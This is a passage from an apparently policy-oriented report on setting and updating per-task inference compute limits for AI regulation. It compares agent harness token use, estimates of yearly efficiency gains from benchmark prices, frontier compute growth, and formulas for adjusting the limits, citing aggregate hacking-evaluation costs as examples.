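| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 75,352 | 991 |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 92,639 | 1,226 |
| opencode | 7 of 8 | 131,649 | 1,186 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 260,170 | 1,197 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 288,808 | 1,367 |

Input tokens varied by a factor of 20 between harnesses, and output tokens by only 1.7. The mix of models also differed, but the gap in input was even wider for a single model with 27 billion parameters, which completed the task with 17,416 input tokens in one harness and 2.4 million in another. If the model had to process all of that input from scratch, it would use about 9 × 10^14 FLOP in the first harness and 1.3 × 10^17 in the second, so only the second would exceed a limit of 10^17 FLOP.

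Caching narrows some of these gaps. In runs that used only command-line tools, Claude Code read 28 times as many input tokens as pi, but 98% of them came from the cache, against 88% for pi. If only uncached tokens are counted, Claude Code's gap with pi shrinks to about fivefold, while qwen-code's stays at about twentyfold.

Tool descriptions account for part of the difference. Many harnesses connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing tools to a model. When connected to a code-hosting service, four of the harnesses sent all 44 of the service's tool descriptions with every call, and their completed runs used a median of 217,000 input tokens. Hermes sent seven descriptions, fetched the others when the model requested them, and used 71,000. Only Hermes worked this way, so its other features may explain some of the difference.

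Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report an even larger gap. They ran three harnesses with two models on 50 programming tasks. With one of the models, the Goose harness solved 48% of the tasks using 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode solved 50% using 1.1 million. But Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, and this probably explains much of the fortyfold gap. Alier Forment and colleagues measured nearly all their runs through a single proxy, so their figures are more trustworthy.

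Some waste comes from simple faults. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi-K3 in five harnesses and found that it wrote over four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another on the same tasks. Several harnesses started the model in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and retries. Agents also fetched the same file several times or restated what they had just read.

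Zeng and colleagues then had a second model delete restatements and padding from the agent's reasoning while it worked. On a set of software bugs, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. On a set of tasks with many unfamiliar tools, it removed 46%, and the success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. The experiment shows roughly how much a better agent could leave out, but it did not save compute, because the agent had already written the deleted text and a second model had to read it.

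A shorter working context reduces the input tokens for every later call. In tests by its designers, *GenericAgent* (2026) used 21% fewer tokens than the OpenClaw agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both completed every task. With a different model, it used 69% fewer tokens but completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 95% for OpenClaw.

Shortening the context can make caching less effective, however, because stored results can normally be reused only up to the first token that differs, as *CachePrune* (2026) notes. An agent that cuts its history from 100,000 tokens to 40,000 may have to process all 40,000 again, as many as it would process in 20 cached calls that each add 2,000 new tokens.

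Avoiding failed runs saves the most compute per run, because agents rarely fail early. In the seven-harness study, the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. If one run in five fails and uses twice the compute of a success, each completed task takes an average of 1.5 times the compute of a successful run, and eliminating the failures would save a third of the total.

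Even successful designs vary in how many tokens they use from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the longest runs of a coding problem, measured in tokens, generally used twice as many as the shortest, and that the spread was wider on problems that required more tokens. An agent that typically stays just below a limit will therefore sometimes exceed it on the same task.

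### Which tasks have reliable checkers

Formal mathematics has the best checkers. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model can keep trying without risking a false pass. The checking also does not count as inference compute.

Tests for computer code take almost as little compute to run but are less complete. Brown and colleagues found that one model could fix 15.9% of the real software bugs in a benchmark with one attempt per bug, and 56% with 250. They checked the attempts with the benchmark's tests, but an engineer facing a new bug would often have to write such tests first.

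Where no exact checker exists, extra attempts soon add little. Brown and colleagues found that when a vote or a scoring model picked the answers to the MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting also works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a pool with 12 wrong answers gives the right result 20.5% of the time if the wrong answers all agree, and 97.8% if they all differ.

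Better search should therefore lower required compute most in mathematics and programming, and probably in hacking, where an attack on a test system either works or fails. It should help much less where results must be tested in the physical world. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, 29 attempts made one after another take more than half a year, however little compute each one needs.

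## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling

Shorter reasoning chains, smaller models and better search all reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability, but few people have measured their combined effect in FLOP. Since the leading developers publish prices but not model sizes, most estimates of the rate of efficiency gains are attempts to infer compute from the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

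### The price of a fixed benchmark score

The best-documented estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose headline figures are a yearly fall of 5 to 10 times in price and about 3 times in computation. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

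log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × date in years

The score enters as log(share right ÷ share wrong), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. With natural logarithms, a value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

The main sample excludes any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. This selection suits a per-task limit, because the compute required for a task also depends on the most efficient system. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column also removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

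| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

The result for software bugs rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in price. The other intervals are probably too narrow, because the equation treats all data points as independent, even though a model whose price changed several times appears several times in the data.

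The estimates depend heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the GPQA rate dropped from 5.3× to 3.8×, and the rate for open models dropped from 4.6× to 1.2×. Removing hardware gains brings that last figure below 1, so the progress was concentrated in the best models, and the typical open model may not have become more efficient at all.

### Why other estimates are higher

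Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fall by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Ruiloba Portilla gives the median as 50. In the underlying price table, the slowest fall was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, over 19 months. The fastest was in the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which went from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between May and December 2024. That price fell by a factor of about 60 in seven months, and the yearly figure extrapolates that pace to 12 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

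The fitted trend lines overstate how fast some prices fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 21 months, or about 27× a year. Epoch AI's fitted line starts at $53 and ends at $0.08, which gives the published rate of 40× a year.

Epoch AI priced tokens, whereas Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. Gundlach and colleagues think this explains part of the gap, since a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. It is probably not the main explanation, because none of the models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's table is a reasoning model, so the length of answers can't have changed much. The short periods and the small number of models behind each line seem more important.

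Ruiloba Portilla's own estimate also suggests that measuring cost per task rather than per token matters less than one might expect. He calculated the cost of running Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a broad collection of tests, and fitted a separate trend for the cheapest model above each of several scores. The median trend was a fall of 73× a year. An earlier analysis by Scher, based on the price per token, found 82×.

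The rate estimated from the same data varies greatly with how the trends are weighted. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the trends with smaller statistical errors, the rate rose to 32,000× a year. When he also dropped the trend for scores of 20 and above, it fell to 27×. That trend began with o1, which was expensive per token and generated many tokens, so later models looked cheap by comparison.

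One trend can dominate the average. Suppose one score has a trend of 30× a year and another has 100,000×, and the second trend's statistical error is a third as large. The second then gets nine times the weight, and the average, taken in logarithms, is about 44,000×. A small error means only that the points lie close to a line, not that the line describes AI in general.

More recent work gives lower figures than the median of 73×. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over three years and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. The factor was 7 to 10 for games such as chess and 16 to 19 for mathematics. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis' cost per task and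 estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured something slightly different, the expected cost of one correct answer:

cost of a correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ chance that the attempt is right

The cost per correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so a one-cent attempt that succeeds a quarter of the time costs four cents per correct answer. This measure assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 on AIME 2024. Both are sets of competition mathematics problems, so the yearly factor can differ about eightfold even between closely related tasks. Erol and colleagues found that common ways of using extra inference usually raise the cost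 per correct answer, and that better models did more to lower it.

A regulator who followed only price lists would see much slower progress. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. But prices listed by tier don't adjust for the fact that a mid-tier model in 2026 can do far more than one from 2024.

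| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | Market tier | 1.9× |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | One correct answer | 3.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | 5–10× |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on one benchmark | 13× |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | One correct answer | 24.5× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, without the o1 trend | Score on a broad index | 27× |
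| CatalystNeuro | Score on a broad index | 30× |
| Epoch AI, median | Benchmark score, priced per token | 50× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | Score on a broad index | 73× |

### New capabilities get cheaper fastest

How recently a score was first reached explains much of the remaining disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate trends for different score bands on GPQA Diamond and found that the price fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× a year in the lowest.

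Roodman and Bye also found that the price of reaching a given score falls fastest at first. When a model first reaches the score, the price is falling by 66% a quarter, a rate of 75× a year. Two years later it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. If the decline slows evenly between those rates, the price drops about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Models first reached most of the scores in the highest bands recently, so the data for those bands mostly cover the steep early decline.

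In one of their examples, the cost fell even faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, which they put at a 725-fold fall, or about 80× a year.

OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who cite ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the same result would cost $30 per task after two years. On Roodman and Bye's curve, it would cost about $9. One result isn't enough to tell which estimate is more accurate.

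Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium while they have a new capability to themselves, and that competition then removes it. If so, part of the early fall in price reflects shrinking markups rather than falling compute. But distillation would produce the same early fall, since it can begin as soon as a strong model exists.

The slow rates at low scores partly reflect which models providers sell. In Epoch AI's table, the cheapest model that matches GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU scores 75%. A model that only just matched GPT-3 would presumably need less compute, but no provider in the table sells one for less. Once the smallest commercial models exceed a score, the price of reaching that score is a poor measure of the compute required, which may still be falling.

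### What prices reveal about FLOP

Converting a price trend into a FLOP trend requires removing every factor that lowers prices without changing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues removed two of these factors, cheaper hardware and profit margins.

For hardware, they assumed that the cost of a given level of computing performance falls by 30% a year, so they divided each rate by 1.43. In the title of the source they cite, however, 30% is the improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. With that figure, the rates for open models would be about 3.5× and 3.6× instead of 3.2× and 3.3×, a small change compared with the confidence intervals.

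To account for changes in profit margins, the study used open models. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as prices for open models on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on Mock AIME. This method does not account for providers that sell below cost, whose investors pay for part of the fall in price.

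The remaining decline still includes improvements in serving, which means running a model for many customers at once. If a provider keeps its chips twice as busy by handling more requests together, each answer costs half as much but uses the same number of FLOP. Such a change over the 19 months of Gundlach and colleagues' data would account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the FLOP rate on GPQA Diamond would be 2.1× a year instead of 3.2×.

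Newer chips have also improved in ways that operation counts don't measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips, which often limit inference more than arithmetic does. By that measure, each unit of computing capacity did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. If chips improved as much in 2024 and 2025, dividing by the price of raw computation leaves some of the hardware gain in the rate attributed to algorithms. Removing it would lower that rate from 3.2× to about 1.8×.

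Other errors make the figure of 3× too low. The provider of a mixture-of-experts model still pays for memory to hold all of its parameters, so when developers switch to such designs, the FLOP required fall faster than prices. The size of this effect is unknown, so the net error could go in either direction.

A comparison in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) shows that the rate of decline can depend heavily on the unit used to measure it. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold in eight months (a yearly rate of 25×), but the cost fell only about threefold (5× a year) because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. FLOP fell as fast as tokens if the two models used the same compute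 per token, but only as fast as dollars if compute per token rose in line with the price.

Energy use offers a more direct check. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found that the energy efficiency of models run on local machines rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, after controlling for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year, but if the gain took two years, it is only about 1.8× a year. Energy use is not proportional to FLOP either, but the result is a reason to take rates below 3× a year seriously.

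### Evidence from training compute

Researchers have measured the compute needed for training in FLOP and over a longer period. Tadepalli (2026) combined three such estimates with the price-based one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper is about whether AI research could speed itself up, which depends partly on how fast inference becomes more efficient.

| Quantity measured | Fall per year | Weight |
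|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open models, hardware removed | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classification | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Language-model training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 1/6 |

The weighted geometric mean is 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Without the last row, the mean would be about 3×.

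That row comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained small models with and without the period's main inventions and found that most helped little. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer that language models use today. That gain grew with scale, from 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Measured progress therefore depends on the size of the models compared, and a rate from the largest systems may not hold for small ones.

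If models follow the rule of thumb of training on twenty tokens of text per parameter, inference compute per token scales with the square root of training compute, so a fall of 2.7× a year in training compute becomes a fall of 1.6× a year in compute per token. Estimates based on training also leave out the savings from distillation, shorter reasoning and training on more text. The price-based estimate for open models includes these savings, so it is the better guide for a per-task limit despite its other weaknesses.

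### Whether the rates hold outside public tests

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI considers its earlier price estimates unusually vulnerable to this problem, and notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere. If the problem gets worse over time, efficiency will seem to improve faster than it really does. Suppose leaked questions made the cheapest model look three times as efficient as it really was. If they did so in both 2025 and 2026, the measured rate would still be right. But if that factor rose from one to three over the year, a true 3× fall in the compute needed would look like 9×. The risk is greatest with old public tests, because their questions have had the longest to spread.

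A test also becomes less useful once most models do well on it. Near the top of the scale, which model ranks higher can depend on a few ambiguous questions, and the cheapest model that passes may have passed by luck. Gundlach and colleagues' main sample selects the cheapest passing models, which could be one reason its rates are higher than those for all models.

None of these studies measured a hazardous task. Developers compete to do well on mathematics, science and coding, and many try to keep their models from helping with weapons. The compute needed for a task that nobody optimizes for might fall more slowly, perhaps closer to the rate for all models than to the rate for the best ones. But a person who wanted a dangerous capability could optimize for it, for instance by fine-tuning a small open model on the relevant material. Hacking is probably closest to the measured tasks, since it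 draws on the same coding skills and its results can be checked reliably. However, the most relevant benchmark for hacking, SWE-bench Verified, has the least certain rate, and there is no comparable data for laboratory work.

### Rates for a FLOP limit and a dollar limit

For a FLOP limit, a reasonable central estimate is 3× a year, with a defensible range of 2× to 8×. The lower end accounts for the energy study and serving improvements in the price data, and the upper end matches the top of the confidence intervals for open models. For a dollar limit, the central estimate is about 10× a year, which is between Gundlach and colleagues' estimates and Roodman and Bye's 13×. The range is from 5× to the 30× suggested by the broad index.

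| | FLOP limit | Dollar limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central yearly rate | 3× | 10× |
| Range | 2–8× | 5–30× |
| Years until a task at 100 times the limit falls below it | 2.2–6.6 | 1.4–2.9 |

These rates are averages over capabilities of different ages. A limit meant to catch a dangerous capability would matter most just after a model first achieves it, when prices fall fastest. Removing the effects of hardware and profit margins from the 37-fold price fall in the first year, using Gundlach and colleagues' factors, suggests that the FLOP required falls 10- to 23-fold, though nobody has measured this directly. If required compute falls 15-fold in the first year and 3-fold in each later year, a task that initially needs 100 times the compute limit drops below it after 2.7 years. At a steady 3-fold fall per year, it would take 4.2 years.

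## Why the hardest tasks use more compute each year

The compute needed for a fixed result falls every year, but the most advanced uses of AI require more and more of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Those figures are in dollars, and a dollar buys about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computation each year, so the number of operations probably rose faster, by a factor of roughly 4 to 25. Higher markups on the newest models would lower that estimate.

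A longer record gives a similar rate. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), says that models grew about 4,000-fold in size over seven years, and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. The basic formula multiplies the two, so compute per task grew about 400-million-fold, or about 17× a year. If recent models activate only a tenth of their parameters for each token, the rate is about 12× a year.

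### How much progress comes from heavier use

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores rise when spending stays constant. The table converts their results into odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Yearly rise in odds | Yearly rise at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.7× | 2.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0× | 2.4× |
| Mock AIME | 13× | 9× |

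On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress, measured on a log scale, is associated with higher spending. The share is under a fifth on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly making models more expensive to run. These results describe models that offered good value at release. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time.

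Newer models can also benefit from more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores generally peaked at larger token budgets in later groups, except on a test of reasoning over long texts. But returns diminished in every period, and the run with the most tokens usually did not score best.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Most of these benchmarks consist of short problems, but agents now work on tasks that would take a person days. Evaluators have begun to report success at several token budgets instead of one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking, software and other work. According to its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026), the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, even counting only the successful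 run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Those round numbers rise more steeply than its own fitted curve, on which a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens. One of its hacking tests, The Last Ones, gives a better sense of scale. It is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week of work would take 60 million tokens.

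Larger budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
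| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it rests on 12 problems. Scores on TerminalBench rose little, partly because its budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not.

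The most compute-intensive documented projects far exceed these budgets. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that took a Claude model 60 hours and about $100,000. A second project cost about the same and produced a billion output tokens. If the model has 50 billion active parameters, the output alone took 10^20 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the bug fix described at the start.

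Ord asks whether agents also use more compute for each hour of human work they replace. From a chart by METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, he estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. He calls the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate and notes that the prices used for OpenAI's models may be too high. His method may also overstate hourly costs, because it divides a spending limit that has to cover the longest tasks a model sometimes solves by the length of a task it solves half the time. But compute per task rises with task length even if the hourly rate stays the same.

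### Why both trends hold at once

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how compute use can grow even as requirements fall. It distinguishes an access effect, where greater efficiency lets more people afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where the same budget buys better performance. Through the performance effect, those with the largest budgets can reach capabilities that nobody had before. The paper applies this distinction to the cost of training, adapting it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

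Suppose the inference compute needed for a given task falls threefold in a year. A person who can use 10^17 FLOP per task can then do work that used to take 3 × 10^17, which others were already doing. A company that can use 10^20 can do work that would have taken 3 × 10^20, which perhaps nobody had tried. The company may also raise its compute budget, since harder work is often worth more.

Whether compute at the frontier rises depends on how much harder the new tasks are:

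growth in compute for the hardest task = growth in difficulty ÷ efficiency rate

Difficulty here means the compute a task would have taken with last year's systems. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a small improvement takes 100 times as much inference while prices fall tenfold, so the best result costs ten times as much.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of their study. On four of the six, the newer models also used fewer output tokens for the tasks they solved.

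The performance effect weakens when a task has a maximum level of performance. Pilz and colleagues mention software for reading handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More compute barely improves that accuracy, so efficiency gains only reduce the compute the task needs.

### Two errors of a fixed limit

A fixed limit misses old dangerous capabilities once the compute they need falls below it, and it catches more and more ordinary work. In a hypothetical case with a limit of 10^18 FLOP, a dangerous task starts at ten times the limit, and the compute it needs falls threefold a year. The heaviest ordinary work starts at a tenth of the limit, and its compute use grows fourfold a year, which is near the low end of the range for record-setting models.

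| Years | Dangerous task | Heaviest ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^19, covered | 10^17, not covered |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^18, covered | 4 × 10^17, not covered |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^18, covered | 1.6 × 10^18, covered |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^17, not covered | 6.4 × 10^18, covered |

After just under two years, the ordinary work uses more compute than the dangerous task needs. From then on, changing the limit can't fix the rule, because any limit low enough to cover the dangerous task also covers the ordinary work.

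AISI's hacking tests show how quickly the first error can develop. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have allowed hacking tasks almost six times as long each year. A FLOP limit might have slowed this growth if the newer models used more compute per token.

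Prices fell even faster. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models that anyone can download with earlier models that only their developers can run. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Opus cost $12.50. Some of that gap is probably markup rather than compute. DeepSeek's model also got less far in The Last Ones than a weaker Claude model did, so the price drop did not yet extend to whole attacks.

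Soon afterwards, more models began to complete whole attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. At Kimi K3's rate, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, or up to a billion tokens. A limit that counts all attempts together might catch that person at first, but as such models succeed more often, attackers will need fewer attempts and their total use will exceed the limit by less.

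The second error already affects ordinary programming. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether models can rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though models may have seen some of the original programs in training. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, a hundred times the budget for The Last Ones.

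### Do new dangers appear first in expensive runs?

The best argument for a fixed limit is that it needs to catch a danger only once. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover most dangerous capabilities first, because such capabilities probably require high performance. If the same holds for inference, the first successful attack of a new kind will be a high-compute run by a well-funded organisation. A report of that run would warn the authorities before the capability needs much less compute, so the limit would have been useful even if later runs fell below it.

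Some evidence supports this. Models solved around 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and The Last Ones required 30 million. The warning would be short, though, because AISI found that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Even heavy runs in hacking tests use little compute compared with other work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

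| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Short hacking task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average |
| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| Rebuilding the biology toolkit | $251 |
| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks | $2,600 |
| Attack on HAWK | About $100,000 |

A limit equivalent to $50 would catch the network attack but also both programming projects. A limit of $1,000 would miss the attack.

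New capabilities come from better models as well as larger budgets. With the same 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached 28.5. All of these runs would count the same under a per-task limit. The limit would also give no special warning when a new model first completed the attack, because older models would already have exceeded it in failed attempts.

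Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models are a further exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools may never need a run that uses much compute, yet Pilz and colleagues warn that they could help someone design a biological weapon.

The argument is therefore strongest for long tasks done by general-purpose models, and for the period just after a regulator sets the limit. As long as few runs exceed the limit, an official can investigate each one. Once companies routinely use billions of tokens to write software, most reported runs will be harmless, and the first dangerous one will be hard to find.

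## Formulas for updating the limit

A regulator can revise a per-task limit by hand or write a formula into the rule that revises it automatically. Heim and Koessler (2024) describe the same choice for training thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, and add that regulators should be free to correct even a threshold that updates automatically. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, some proposals would have training thresholds revised periodically as algorithms improve. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, suggests dynamic training thresholds instead of static ones.

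None of these works gives a formula for inference compute per task. The four formulas below adapt published ideas about training thresholds and capability tests. Any numbers without a cited source are invented.

### A scheduled cut

The simplest rule lowers the limit by the same factor every year:

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ (assumed yearly rate)^t

The regulator can lower the limit on a fixed schedule using only an estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If it assumes that efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^18 FLOP falls to 3.3 × 10^17 after one year and 1.1 × 10^17 after two. Companies can plan years ahead, and nobody can change the limit by withholding results.

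But any error in the rate compounds. After t years the limit is wrong by a factor of (true rate ÷ assumed rate)^t:

| True yearly rate, if the regulator assumes 3× | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5 times too low | 2.3 times too low | 3.4 times too low |
| 3× | Right | Right | Right |
| 8× | 2.7 times too high | 7 times too high | 19 times too high |
| 10× | 3.3 times too high | 11 times too high | 37 times too high |

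The rates of 2× and 8× are the ends of the plausible range for FLOP given earlier. Estimates for training compute are further apart. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites figures from 3× to 60× a year. A schedule based on the lower figure would set the limit 400 times too high after two years if the higher one were correct.

A constant rate is also a poor fit for a new capability. If required compute falls 15-fold in the first year and threefold in each later year, a limit that is cut threefold every year will be five times too high after one year and will stay five times too high. The regulator could make the first cut larger, but dangerous capabilities won't all appear in the same year, and a single schedule can't restart for each one.

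A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses a buffer instead of a schedule. It sets its training thresholds below the level expected to be dangerous, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. A tenfold buffer would last about two years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, and about seven months at 60× a year. The treaty body would also monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, well below the banned level, and have the resulting models evaluated, so that it could adjust the thresholds if smaller runs became dangerous.

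A regulator could use the same idea to correct a scheduled cut by inspecting a random sample of the tasks that use between a tenth of the limit and the full limit. If the sample included dangerous work, the schedule would be too slow.

### An index of reference tasks

Instead of assuming a rate, a regulator can measure one. Reference tasks are a fixed set of tasks whose required compute the regulator measures repeatedly. The limit then changes by their geometric mean:

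new limit = old limit × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Here each c is the compute a task requires now divided by the compute it required when the regulator set the old limit. Suppose the compute required for three tasks falls by factors of 2, 5 and 30. The product of these factors is 300 and its cube root is 6.7, so the limit falls by a factor of 6.7. The last column of the table shows what happens if the regulator uses the fastest fall instead.

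| Fall in required compute | Limit after a cut by the mean (6.7×) | Limit after a cut by the fastest fall (30×) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 times too low | 15 times too low |
| 5× | 1.3 times too low | 6 times too low |
| 30× | 4.5 times too high | Right |

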